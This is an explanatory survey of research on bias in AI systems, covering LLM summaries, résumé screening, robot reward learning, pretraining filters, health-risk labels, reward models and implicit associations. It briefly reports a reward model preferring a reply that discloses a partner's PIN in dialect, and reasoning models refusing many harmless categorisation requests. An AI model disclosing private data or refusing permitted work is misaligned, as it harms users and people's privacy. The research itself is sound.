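| Model | Physical health: women, men | Mental health: women, men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391, 15,065 | 3,351, 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | 13,696, 13,618 | 2,930, 2,912 |
| BART | 6,735, 6,734 | 1,608, 1,704 |
| T5 | 5,568, 5,640 | 1,426, 1,379 |

Only Gemma's differences were statistically significant. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. One of its summaries listed a man's hospital treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the summary of the same note about a woman mentioned only "health complications". Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any of Rickman's measures. BART's and T5's summaries for men and women differed in some individual words and occasionally in content. In one case, BART added that a woman was making unwise decisions about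 her care but left this out for the man.

To check whether the extra terms in men's summaries were invented, Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, across all the models, in which a summary contained a diagnosis that was absent from the original note. The difference arose mostly because Gemma left out women's conditions.

Some of the differences were in wording, not content. Gemma used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and might write that a woman "requires assistance" where it called a man unable to manage. A reader can learn from either phrase that the person needs help. The notes were also short, 500 words at most, and the versions of Gemma and Llama 3 were small models from 2024. Rickman did not test whether care managers would offer women less help after reading the summaries.

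Gemma's omissions depended on gender, so they also support the view that models contain unwanted associations. But the remedy for such an association would not repair the omission, because removing "Mrs" and "she" from the finished summary would not restore the missing mention of the chest infection.

### Two explanations of Amazon's résumé tool

Unfair labels and a missing feature could each have made Amazon's hiring tool penalize the word "women's" by the same amount. Suppose, for simplicity, that the word appeared on every woman's résumé and on no man's.

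If unfair recruiters had rated women 2 points below equally good men, an accurate model of their ratings would give the word a weight of −2.

To illustrate the alternative from Isley and colleagues, suppose the ratings were accurate but the representation did not capture some skill worth 10 points. Suppose also that women in the training data had this skill 20 percentage points less often than men with otherwise similar résumés. The formula gives 10 × (−0.2) = −2, so the word receives the same penalty. This is still unfair to a woman who has the skill, because she scores 2 points less than an equally skilled man.

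The developers cannot tell from the résumés and ratings which explanation is right, because the average rating for any given representation is the same in both cases. Recording the missing skill would help, because the penalty would then disappear if the ratings had been fair and remain if they had not. Data on job performance would also help, although an employer has it only for the people it hired. If the ratings were unfair, women would do better work than men with the same score, by 2 points on average, whereas they would do equally well if the only problem was the missing skill.

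Isley and colleagues do not test their explanation on Amazon's data, but they found what seems to be a real example in their admissions data. A model trained on embeddings and the officers' actual scores rated the male version of an application 0.64 points lower than the female version, though the estimate is rough (±0.56). The officers' scores showed no significant gender gap after the researchers accounted for 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Models with a broader set of features, including information about past academic performance that the embeddings captured poorly, also showed virtually no bias. The first model's bias therefore probably came from information missing from the embeddings rather than from officers' bias against men.

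### Robots that learn the wrong lesson

A similar error can occur in reward learning, where a robot infers a person's aims from demonstrations, choices or corrections. The robot typically describes a movement by a short list of features Φ, such as the height of its arm above the table, and chooses the movement with the lowest weighted sum θ·Φ. It has to learn the weights θ.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm because she wants it to stay farther away from her. The robot has no feature for distance from people. However, the push also changes the arm's distance from the table, which the robot does record, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table. The usual learning rule is

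new θ = θ − η(Φ after the push − Φ as planned),

where η sets the size of each step. If the push moves the arm 20 centimetres sideways and 4 centimetres down, only the 4 centimetres appear in Φ. The rule makes height more costly, and the arm stays lower for the rest of the task. As in the hiring example, a recorded feature takes over the weight of a missing one.

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as an attempt to change the recorded features. The robot calculates the gentlest push u* that would have changed them by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

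efficiency = k / [2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)].

Here k is the number of separate forces that make up a push, such as seven for an arm with seven joints. The efficiency is about 17 if someone pushes with a strength of 1.1 when 1 would have been enough, and about 0.15 if they push with a strength of 5. A low value suggests the person wanted something else, so the robot changes its weights less or not at all.

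In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot carrying a cup. When the correction concerned a feature the robot lacked, this method kept the robot closer to the desired movement than learning from every push did. When the robot already had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly. This method keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep its distance.

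*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2022) presents a way for people to teach a robot a missing feature directly. To teach distance from a laptop, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop and guides it away. The robot assumes that the feature gets steadily weaker along this path, called a feature trace. A path of 20 positions then provides 190 ordered pairs, and the person doesn't have to score any position. After learning the feature from several traces, the robot can use ordinary demonstrations or corrections to learn how much the feature matters.

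An alternative is to skip the list of features and train a neural network on the raw positions of the robot and the objects around it. Nothing is then missing from the input, but a few demonstrations fit many aims. Someone who carries a cup around a laptop might want to protect the laptop or might just like curved paths. In experiments with a physical robot arm, learning features separately required less data and generalised better than training on raw positions. The advantage was less clear when novices taught the features in a simulation.

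A robot can also learn too little about a feature on its list, because people cannot pay attention to everything while they demonstrate a task. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on a method that sorts candidate features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant ones, using a language model to judge relevance. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards its conclusions about the poorly taught ones and gives the irrelevant ones almost no weight. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the poorly taught features, explains which features to look at, and asks which movement they prefer.

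In simulations without the explanations, this produced behaviour that scored 13% higher after five questions than behaviour produced by a standard method of choosing questions. In a study with 12 people, both the revised starting beliefs and the explanations helped the robot learn. Explanations were less useful in simulations with only one poorly taught feature. The gains peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about a single feature do not show how to balance it against the others.

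Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. Mistakes in sorting these features carry over into the questions the robot asks. If distance from people is not on the list, the robot will never ask about it.

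## The view that the fault lies in the data and the labels

The features that a learned representation captures depend on the examples the network has seen and on what it had to predict. On this view, a network learns a stereotype because its training text contains one, and it fails to learn a relevant feature because too few examples show it or because learning it does not help predict the label. Developers should then correct the examples or the labels instead of editing the vectors.

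### How much dialect the training text contains

Language models learn from pretraining corpora, which are very large collections of text, mostly from the web. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can leave out a form of "to be", as in "he running". Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 mainly English corpora for AAL with a classifier that had learned from tweets how different groups write. These are some of their results:

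| Corpus | Share of documents classified as AAL |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 before removal of pages with blocked words | 0.11% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu keeps only educational text, so the researchers treated it as a baseline. RedPajama has the next lowest share, about 7 documents in every 100,000. RedPajama-v2 has the highest share and has had relatively little filtering.

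Many of the documents behind these figures contain no AAL. Three native speakers trained in linguistics read a sample from C4. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50–60%, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 90% or more. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or names of musicians, such as Lil Wayne. The true share may therefore be even lower, although the classifier could also have missed AAL in documents that do not resemble tweets.

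The texts that did contain AAL were often unnatural. The readers judged 51% of those in C4 unlikely to be by a native speaker, and thought most of these were not written by a person at all. Others came from companies that imitated the dialect on social media. About 12% of the documents classified as AAL shared a run of at least eight tokens (words or parts of words) with hip hop lyrics, which are a genuine use of AAL but differ from everyday speech. The readers rated 24.5% of the texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but that figure is rough because they hardly agreed on which ones.

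### What the filters discard

Developers filter web text before training on it. C4's filter deletes every page that contains a word from a fixed list. Deas and colleagues found that this reduced the corpus from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of 8%, but removed 37% of the documents classified as African American Language (AAL). Leaving out "to be" was the most common AAL feature before filtering and was much rarer in the documents that remained.

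Newer filters are usually models. Some detect whether a text is in English or toxic, some compare it with sources that developers consider good, such as Wikipedia and books, and some use a language model to rate its quality. Deas and colleagues ran 16 of them on equal numbers of African American Language (AAL) and mainstream documents from RedPajama-v2, and 13 were more likely to discard the AAL documents. Two of the three exceptions were trained with Wikipedia as the example of good text.

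This comparison has a weakness. The researchers selected documents to which the classifier assigned an AAL probability of at least 80%, but most of these documents in C4 did not contain AAL. Some of the filters may have been rejecting lists of search terms, as they should.

A second experiment avoided this problem by using known sources of AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or song lyrics. Natural speech therefore passes the filters fairly well, but such transcripts are rare online. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

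They did not train models on these corpora, so they did not measure how the shortage affects a representation. Outside researchers also cannot access the corpora behind many commercial models. But a network that sees a dialect mainly in lyrics and advertising has little chance to learn what its speakers mean in a letter or an essay.

### Faces that the test sets left out

The best-known evidence about coverage comes from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two existing collections of test images, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so a program could score well on them while misclassifying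 many darker-skinned people. The study did not examine the companies' training data.

When researchers repeated the test in August 2018, all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points, and Microsoft's gap between the best- and worst-served groups had shrunk from 20.8 points to 1.5. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. The improvements show that the errors were not inherent in the task, but not how far the companies relied on new training images to correct them.

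Adding more people from an underserved group to a dataset helps more in some cases than in others. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a way to decide which data to collect. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct a few hundred records from each group, and use its errors to estimate how many examples the group needs. They do the same for the groups combined. They then compare the estimates to decide whether to recommend collecting equal numbers from each group or concentrating on one.

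They tried this on chest X-rays and measured bias as the gap in AUC between Black and white patients. Across nine diagnoses, the gap shrank by 29% to 96.5%. For a collapsed lung, the AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.70 for Black patients and stayed at 0.73 for white patients. For consolidation, the gap narrowed, but the AUC fell by 0.04 in both groups. With a larger and more accurate network, the gap for a collapsed lung narrowed only from 0.074 to 0.070. Choosing the data carefully helped in many of these cases but did not eliminate the gaps.

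### A label that measured spending instead of illness

A system can have plenty of data about every group and still learn the wrong thing if its label is biased. Health systems in the United States use software to find patients who need extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

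The tool received a year of each patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the total cost of the patient's care in the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for the programme, and doctors considered others who scored above the 55th percentile.

Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs (the label Y′ in the notation of the opening section) but different needs for care (the true quality Y). At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

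The two results fit together because the health system spent an average of $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues mention several likely reasons. Poorer patients can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, even with insurance, and Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them. A model that predicts cost accurately has to reproduce this difference, whatever features it uses.

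To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a score without the bias. They replaced the healthiest selected white patients with sicker Black patients who had just missed the threshold, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model knows in advance. The researchers therefore also trained three new models in the same way, without race, changing only the label. For the top 3% of patients under each model, they found:

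| Label | Black patients | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients, a much smaller increase than in the simulation. The model trained to predict illness was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones.

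Doctors did little to correct the original score. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made the figure 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index of cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable". This reduction is perhaps the strongest result for the view that the fault lies in the data and labels, because the patients, the input features and the training procedure stayed the same.

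Discovering the problem required access to health records, because the score looked fair when judged by its own label. Gulamali and colleagues tried to detect it from a sample of 1,024 patients. Among patients at high risk of large total costs, they estimated that the number of examples needed for each group differed between Black and white patients by a factor of about 1.4. They found no significant difference when they used chronic conditions as the label. Their method compares candidate labels, so someone must already have thought of a better one.

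### Why more features can make predictions worse

Adding features to a representation that lacks them can make predictions of the true outcome worse when the label is biased, as Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*. This can happen even though a new feature generally improves predictions of the label.

Suppose a model already uses some features X, and its developers consider adding another feature, Z. Three numbers determine what happens:

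- c is the weight that Z receives when the model learns to predict the label Y′.
- b is the weight that Z would receive if the model could learn from the true outcome Y.
- V is the average variance of Z among people with the same X, so it measures how much new information Z provides.

If Z enters the prediction as a simple weighted term, their theorem implies that adding it changes the mean squared error on the true outcome by

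V × c × (c − 2b).

A positive result means that the predictions get worse. This always happens if c and b have opposite signs, because the model then adjusts its scores in the wrong direction. It also happens if b is zero and c is not. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues state these two conditions. The formula also gives a positive result in a third case, when both weights have the same sign but c is more than twice as large as b. The adjustment is then in the right direction but so large that the predictions would be better without it. If the label is fair with respect to Z, c equals b and the error falls by V × b².

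In the opening example about job candidates, every woman's label was lowered by 3 points, and gender had no effect on true quality given the test result and public service. Here b is 0, c is −3 and V is 0.24, so adding gender raises the mean squared error by 0.24 × 9 = 2.16. Calculating the error directly from the scores gives the same increase, from 2.34 to 4.5.

The weights can also have opposite signs for less obvious reasons. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe a court that wants to predict crime but has data only on arrests. Take two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person is more likely to be arrested again. But it takes fewer offences to build up the same record where there are more police, so the person has probably committed fewer crimes and, if neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, will probably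 commit fewer in future. A model trained on arrests, with neighbourhood as an input, still gives this person a higher risk score.

They tested this with records of 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Since nobody can observe all crimes, they simulated future offences under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighbourhood gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record. Including it was better if those people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Developers can calculate c from their data, but b depends on the outcome they cannot see, so they have to assume something about how the labels arose.

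The health-cost case is easier to check because measures of both cost and illness are available. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used an artificial version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with 150 features covering demographics, current health and past costs, and the other with only the 128 features about current health. They counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size, and it also selected more Black patients.

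Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding features generally helps when the label differs from the true outcome only by random noise that is independent of everything else. But their work also means that developers cannot safely repair an incomplete representation by adding every available feature unless they know something about the labels.

### Preferences as labels

Chatbots are often trained on preference labels, which people produce by choosing the better of two replies to the same prompt. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, and train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. A reward model that misjudges a dialect could therefore affect how the chatbot responds to everyone who uses that dialect.

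*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. A second version of every text was made using rules that convert mainstream grammar and spelling to African American Language (AAL). For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?". The meaning should stay the same, so a reward model should prefer the same reply in both versions.

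All 17 models chose the preferred reply less often in the AAL version. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 in the worst cases, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. On the question about the PIN, one model correctly preferred a refusal in mainstream English, but in AAL it preferred the reply that revealed the number.

All 17 models also scored a reply in mainstream English higher than the same reply in AAL, whether the prompt was in AAL or mainstream English. Training a chatbot on these scores would push it towards mainstream English however the user wrote. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues mention research in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy than one that used standard English. The loss of accuracy is harder to defend, because it means the models became worse at recognising a helpful or safe answer.

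Automatic translation may have caused part of the effect. AAL speakers who checked the translation rules found that the rules preserved meaning well, but rated the naturalness of the altered spellings at only about 3 out of 5. A reward model might penalise awkward text in any dialect. The researchers also scored 2,365 pairs of texts, mostly tweets, that people had written or translated. Six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts, unlike the text that reward models normally score. Together, the two experiments therefore provide weaker evidence of a general penalty on AAL than the first does alone.

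Mire and colleagues found little AAL in the datasets used to train reward models and think this could partly explain the drop in accuracy. But they warn that collecting more AAL data would not fully solve the problem, partly because a model may already have learned racial prejudice in pretraining, and preference training may only hide it.

### What better data cannot supply

The main objection to this view is that better data cannot supply a feature that no one recorded. In the opening example, even fair labels and unlimited data could not make up for the missing record of public service.

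A better label can only make a network use information already in the data. Changing the label worked in the health-cost case because the hospital already had information about patients' illnesses, and the network in the knee pain study could only find damage that was visible on the X-ray. The improved health label, a count of chronic conditions, depends on diagnoses, so it can still miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor. These may include some of the patients whose illness the cost label understated.

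Part of this disagreement is about what counts as data. Gulamali and colleagues include both more people and more features in "more data", so by their definition a missing feature is also a fault in the data. Missing features are still harder to detect, because a developer can find underrepresented groups by counting the people in each one, but can't use a count to find a feature that nobody thought to record.

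Sometimes a feature is in the data but its entries are unreliable. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) examines risk scores that use a patient's family history of disease, which medical data underreport more for some racial groups than for others. A score that left out race underestimated the risk of Black participants. When the researchers added race, the share of Black participants in the half with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The adjustment corrects for the gap on average but cannot identify which participants have a family history missing from their records.

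## Whether bias should be measured in representations or in decisions

People experience an automated evaluation only through its decisions and what it shows them. Researchers who hold the fourth view therefore think a bias score for an embedding means little until someone measures what a system does with that embedding.

Vectors and decisions can differ in bias because the bias in a linear score is s·α, where s is the change in the vector and α is the set of weights in the scoring formula. Suppose that changing only the indications of gender moves one entry of the vector by 2. If the formula gives that entry no weight, the score stays the same. If the change instead moves an entry by only 0.1, but that entry has a weight of 30, the score changes by 3 points. Measuring the vectors gives s but not α, and everyone who builds a system on the embedding fits a different α.

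### Which harm a bias score stands for

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in software that processes text. Embeddings were the most common subject, with 54 papers. The survey compared the harm that motivated each paper with the harm that its method measured or tried to reduce.

An existing distinction separates allocative harm from representational harm. Allocative harm occurs when a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly, as when a résumé screener rejects qualified women. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. A search engine that shows only men for "engineer" causes representational harm even if nobody loses a job as a result.

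Thirty papers gave allocative harm as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty gave stereotyping, a form of representational harm, as a motive, and 58 proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Another 23 papers gave a vague motive or none. Papers on embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by citing possible effects on applications such as résumé filtering without measuring those effects. Bolukbasi and colleagues, for example, warned that sexist embeddings could introduce bias into real systems.

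Researchers used the word "bias" in several senses. They applied "racial bias" to an embedding that places African American names near unpleasant words, which concerns the people a text mentions. They also applied it to a filter that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive, which affects the people who write the tweets.

Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, in addition to the harm done by decisions, and to state which behaviour harms whom and why. An embedding's geometry by itself fits the definition of neither kind of harm, because the public never sees it, but a system that uses the embedding can do both.

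### Whether a bias score measures bias

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, such as a person's socioeconomic status, from the procedure used to measure it. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so measuring one always involves assumptions. Even income can be measured incorrectly. A British benefits system added up claimants' wages over a rolling one-month period, so it could count two monthly salaries of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, as a monthly income of £2,000. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms studied in research on fairness come from mismatches between constructs and their measurements. They add that fairness is a contested construct, so two measures of it can disagree because they reflect different values.

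*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several of the checks in their framework. Three of them are useful for judging WEAT, the association test for word embeddings:

- **Hypothesis validity:** whether the results support what is already known about the construct. WEAT does well here, since it reproduces associations that psychologists had found in people.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether the measure picks up something other than the construct.
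- **Predictive validity:** whether the measure predicts relevant things that researchers can observe, such as errors that affect one group more than another.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, found that the Spanish version of WEAT partly measured grammatical gender, a problem of discriminant validity. Almost all its nouns for science and for art were grammatically feminine, and embeddings tend to place nouns of the same grammatical gender close together. The researchers rebalanced the word lists before using the test.

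### Whether embedding scores predict errors in applications

Their main experiment tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in systems trained on the embeddings. They trained embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and made versions with weaker and stronger stereotypes. One technique removed sentences that fitted or contradicted a stereotype, up to 5% of the training text. The other moved the finished vectors for pairs such as "she" and "housekeeper" farther apart or closer together. For each version, they calculated WEAT scores, trained a system on the vectors and measured how much its errors differed between groups.

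One system's task was to identify the person a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" probably refers to the farmer, but the stereotype that nurses are women could lead a system to choose the nurse. The other systems' task was to detect hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

In the pronoun task, WEAT scores had a moderate positive correlation with the gap in errors when the system used word2vec, but no significant correlation when it used fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall correlation, but for the share of hate speech caught, the correlation was positive for one way of changing the embeddings and negative for the other. In Spanish, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no positive correlation for gender. For hate speech against migrants, they found one only in a single narrow setting and thought it was probably noise.

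The choice of embedding could reverse the bias. Before any changes, the English system that used fastText had 10 points higher precision for hate speech against men than against women, meaning that a larger share of the tweets it flagged as hate speech against men really were hate speech. With word2vec, precision was 4 points lower for hate speech against men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised developers to test applications directly and not to use WEAT to judge whether debiasing works.

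Later work suggests that mismatched tests explain some of these results. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with WEAT word lists taken from the application tests. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) examined a different measure of internal bias, which had correlated strongly with bias in applications when both used the same dataset. The internal measure explained only 2.5% of the variation when it was computed on another dataset. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same measure for a language model's original bias and its bias in prompted tasks, and found that bias can carry over.

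These findings fit the formula s·α. A bias score for an embedding is more likely to predict errors if it tests the same words as the application, because it then measures differences that the application uses. Some of the weakness may also be specific to WEAT. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a study in which another measure of a model's internal representations tracked debiasing better than WEAT.

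### Models that pass explicit tests of bias

Testing outputs is also difficult, because a model can answer one kind of question neutrally and another with a stereotype. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, first gave OpenAI's GPT-4 three standard tests. When a question did not contain enough information to choose between people from different groups, GPT-4 correctly pointed this out 98% of the time. It also treated groups almost equally in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

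The researchers then asked eight models to write one of two words, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each word in a list. They scored the answers as

bias = (share of "girl" words that fit the stereotype) + (share of "boy" words that fit the stereotype) − 1.

In one answer, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the subjects for "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of those for "boy" were in science and mathematics, which gives a bias score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another answer, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives the maximum score of 1. Across the models, Bai and colleagues found consistent bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

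They also tested decisions that compared two people. For example, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to suggest Ben for the management workshop. Bias was weaker in these decisions than in the word lists, but again appeared for 19 stereotypes. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time, which may be why the standard yes-or-no decisions had shown so little bias.

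GPT-4's word associations also predicted its decisions. An increase of 1 in its association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7, raising a 50% chance to 73%. But the decision tasks were designed to mirror the word lists, and GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision that followed.

Bias in OpenAI's embeddings predicted the decisions less well than the word lists did. That comparison is imperfect because the researchers could not access GPT-4's own embeddings and used those of other OpenAI models. With Llama 3, whose embeddings are public, the word lists were still the better predictor.

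These word lists are outputs, so the study does not show that auditors have to inspect vectors. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes where a bias is, in representations or in outputs, from how openly a model expresses it. Bai and colleagues found a less openly expressed bias in outputs, which auditors could reveal by choosing better questions.

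Evidence from other decisions is mixed. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found implicit associations in all ten models tested, and stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical tasks. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) found no reliable link between a model's associations about social status and bias in its decisions.

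Looking inside a model can still help explain its outputs. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found that alignment, the training that makes models follow human values, increased implicit bias in word association. They traced the increase to the models' failure to represent race early in their processing when the context was ambiguous. An audit that treated a drop in racial information in the vectors as progress would have missed this problem.

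### Measuring the effort behind an answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so researchers can measure those steps too. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens in these steps, much as psychologists time people's responses in the Implicit Association Test. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2026.

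In one of ten tests, the researchers told a model to categorise men as related to career and women as related to family, or the other way round. They then asked it to categorise a name such as "Steve". Because the instruction determines the right answer, the researchers measured how much reasoning the model produced before answering.

Four of the five models used more tokens in most tests when the pairing went against a common association. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more on average. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens for stereotypical pairings in the tests on race and gender. All five models used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, so the effect is not specific to social prejudice.

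The models also differed in how often they refused and which requests they refused. Claude refused 21% of the requests, and 84% of these refusals were for stereotypical pairings. o3-mini refused 6%, but 85% of its refusals were for pairings that went against the stereotype. Lee and Lai suggest that differences in safety training explain such patterns.

A longer chain of reasoning does not necessarily lead to a worse decision, because the model might be checking an unexpected instruction. More reasoning can also change a model's associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that it reduced bias on Bai and colleagues' word test in some cases, whereas Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction in their ten models.

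### When the vectors lean female and the answer is male

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) compare representations and outputs more directly in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*. They tested four openly available models that answer questions about images. They used an image generator to make more than 800 pictures of people in 15 occupations. The people's gender was not visible, for example because protective gear covered their faces. A human annotator checked every picture and discarded any that revealed gender.

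When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes mentioned it, usually choosing male. The researchers then asked each model to guess "male" or "female" in one word. These are some of the results, next to the share of women in each occupation in the United States:

| Occupation | Women in the workforce | "Male": Qwen2-VL | "Male": Qwen2.5-VL | "Male": LLaVA | "Male": InternVL2.5 |
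|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Florist | 66% | 85% | 83% | 88% | 82% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12% | 20% | 40% | 12% |

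The models usually predicted that hairdressers and babysitters were male, although they would have predicted mostly women if they had simply followed occupational stereotypes. Only makeup artists were predicted to be mostly female by all four models. No occupation with a mostly male workforce was predicted to be mostly female.

To compare these answers with the representations, the researchers devised the Latent Association Leaning Score, or LALS. These models represent each patch of an image as a vector, which changes from layer to layer of the network. LALS works as follows:

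1. The researchers compile equally long lists of female words, such as "mother" and "she", and male words, such as "father" and "he", and compute a vector for each word.
2. At a given layer, they use an existing method called LatentLens to convert each patch's vector into the same space as the words.
3. They find the 20 words closest to the patch by cosine similarity, subtract the number of male words from the number of female words, and divide by 20. A patch with 15 female and 5 male neighbours scores 0.5.
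4. They average the 5% of patches whose scores are farthest from zero. A negative result leans male and a positive one leans female.

Several checks suggest that the score measures gender associations. It was close to zero for scenes without people and moved in the expected direction when the researchers added a man or a woman. Shuffling the gender labels on the words removed 98% of the signal. On the ambiguous pictures, the output of a probe trained on people of visible gender had a moderate correlation of 0.52 with LALS.

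For firefighters and construction workers, the vectors leaned male from the early layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, they leaned female throughout, though less strongly towards the end. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but this signal faded sharply near the output and in several cases became male. The researchers found no occupation with the reverse pattern, in which the vectors leaned male but most answers were female.

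The mismatch is clearer for some of these occupations than for others. Averaged over the four models, 91% of answers for hairdressers were male, compared with 53% for preschool teachers.

Alignment does not seem to have created this pattern. The version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training also lost the female signal in its late layers, though less sharply. The gender signals also depended on visual details. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal, and giving a construction worker a pink hat roughly halved the male one.

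Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tested whether the middle layers affected the answers. They removed a gender direction from Qwen2-VL's image vectors at layer 16, using the kind of subtraction that Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to words. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. In another experiment, they added a female direction to the middle layers for three occupations that usually got male answers. "Female" answers rose from about 22% to 100%, while adding a random vector of the same size made almost no difference. The samples had only 20 or 30 pictures per occupation, but the changes were large.

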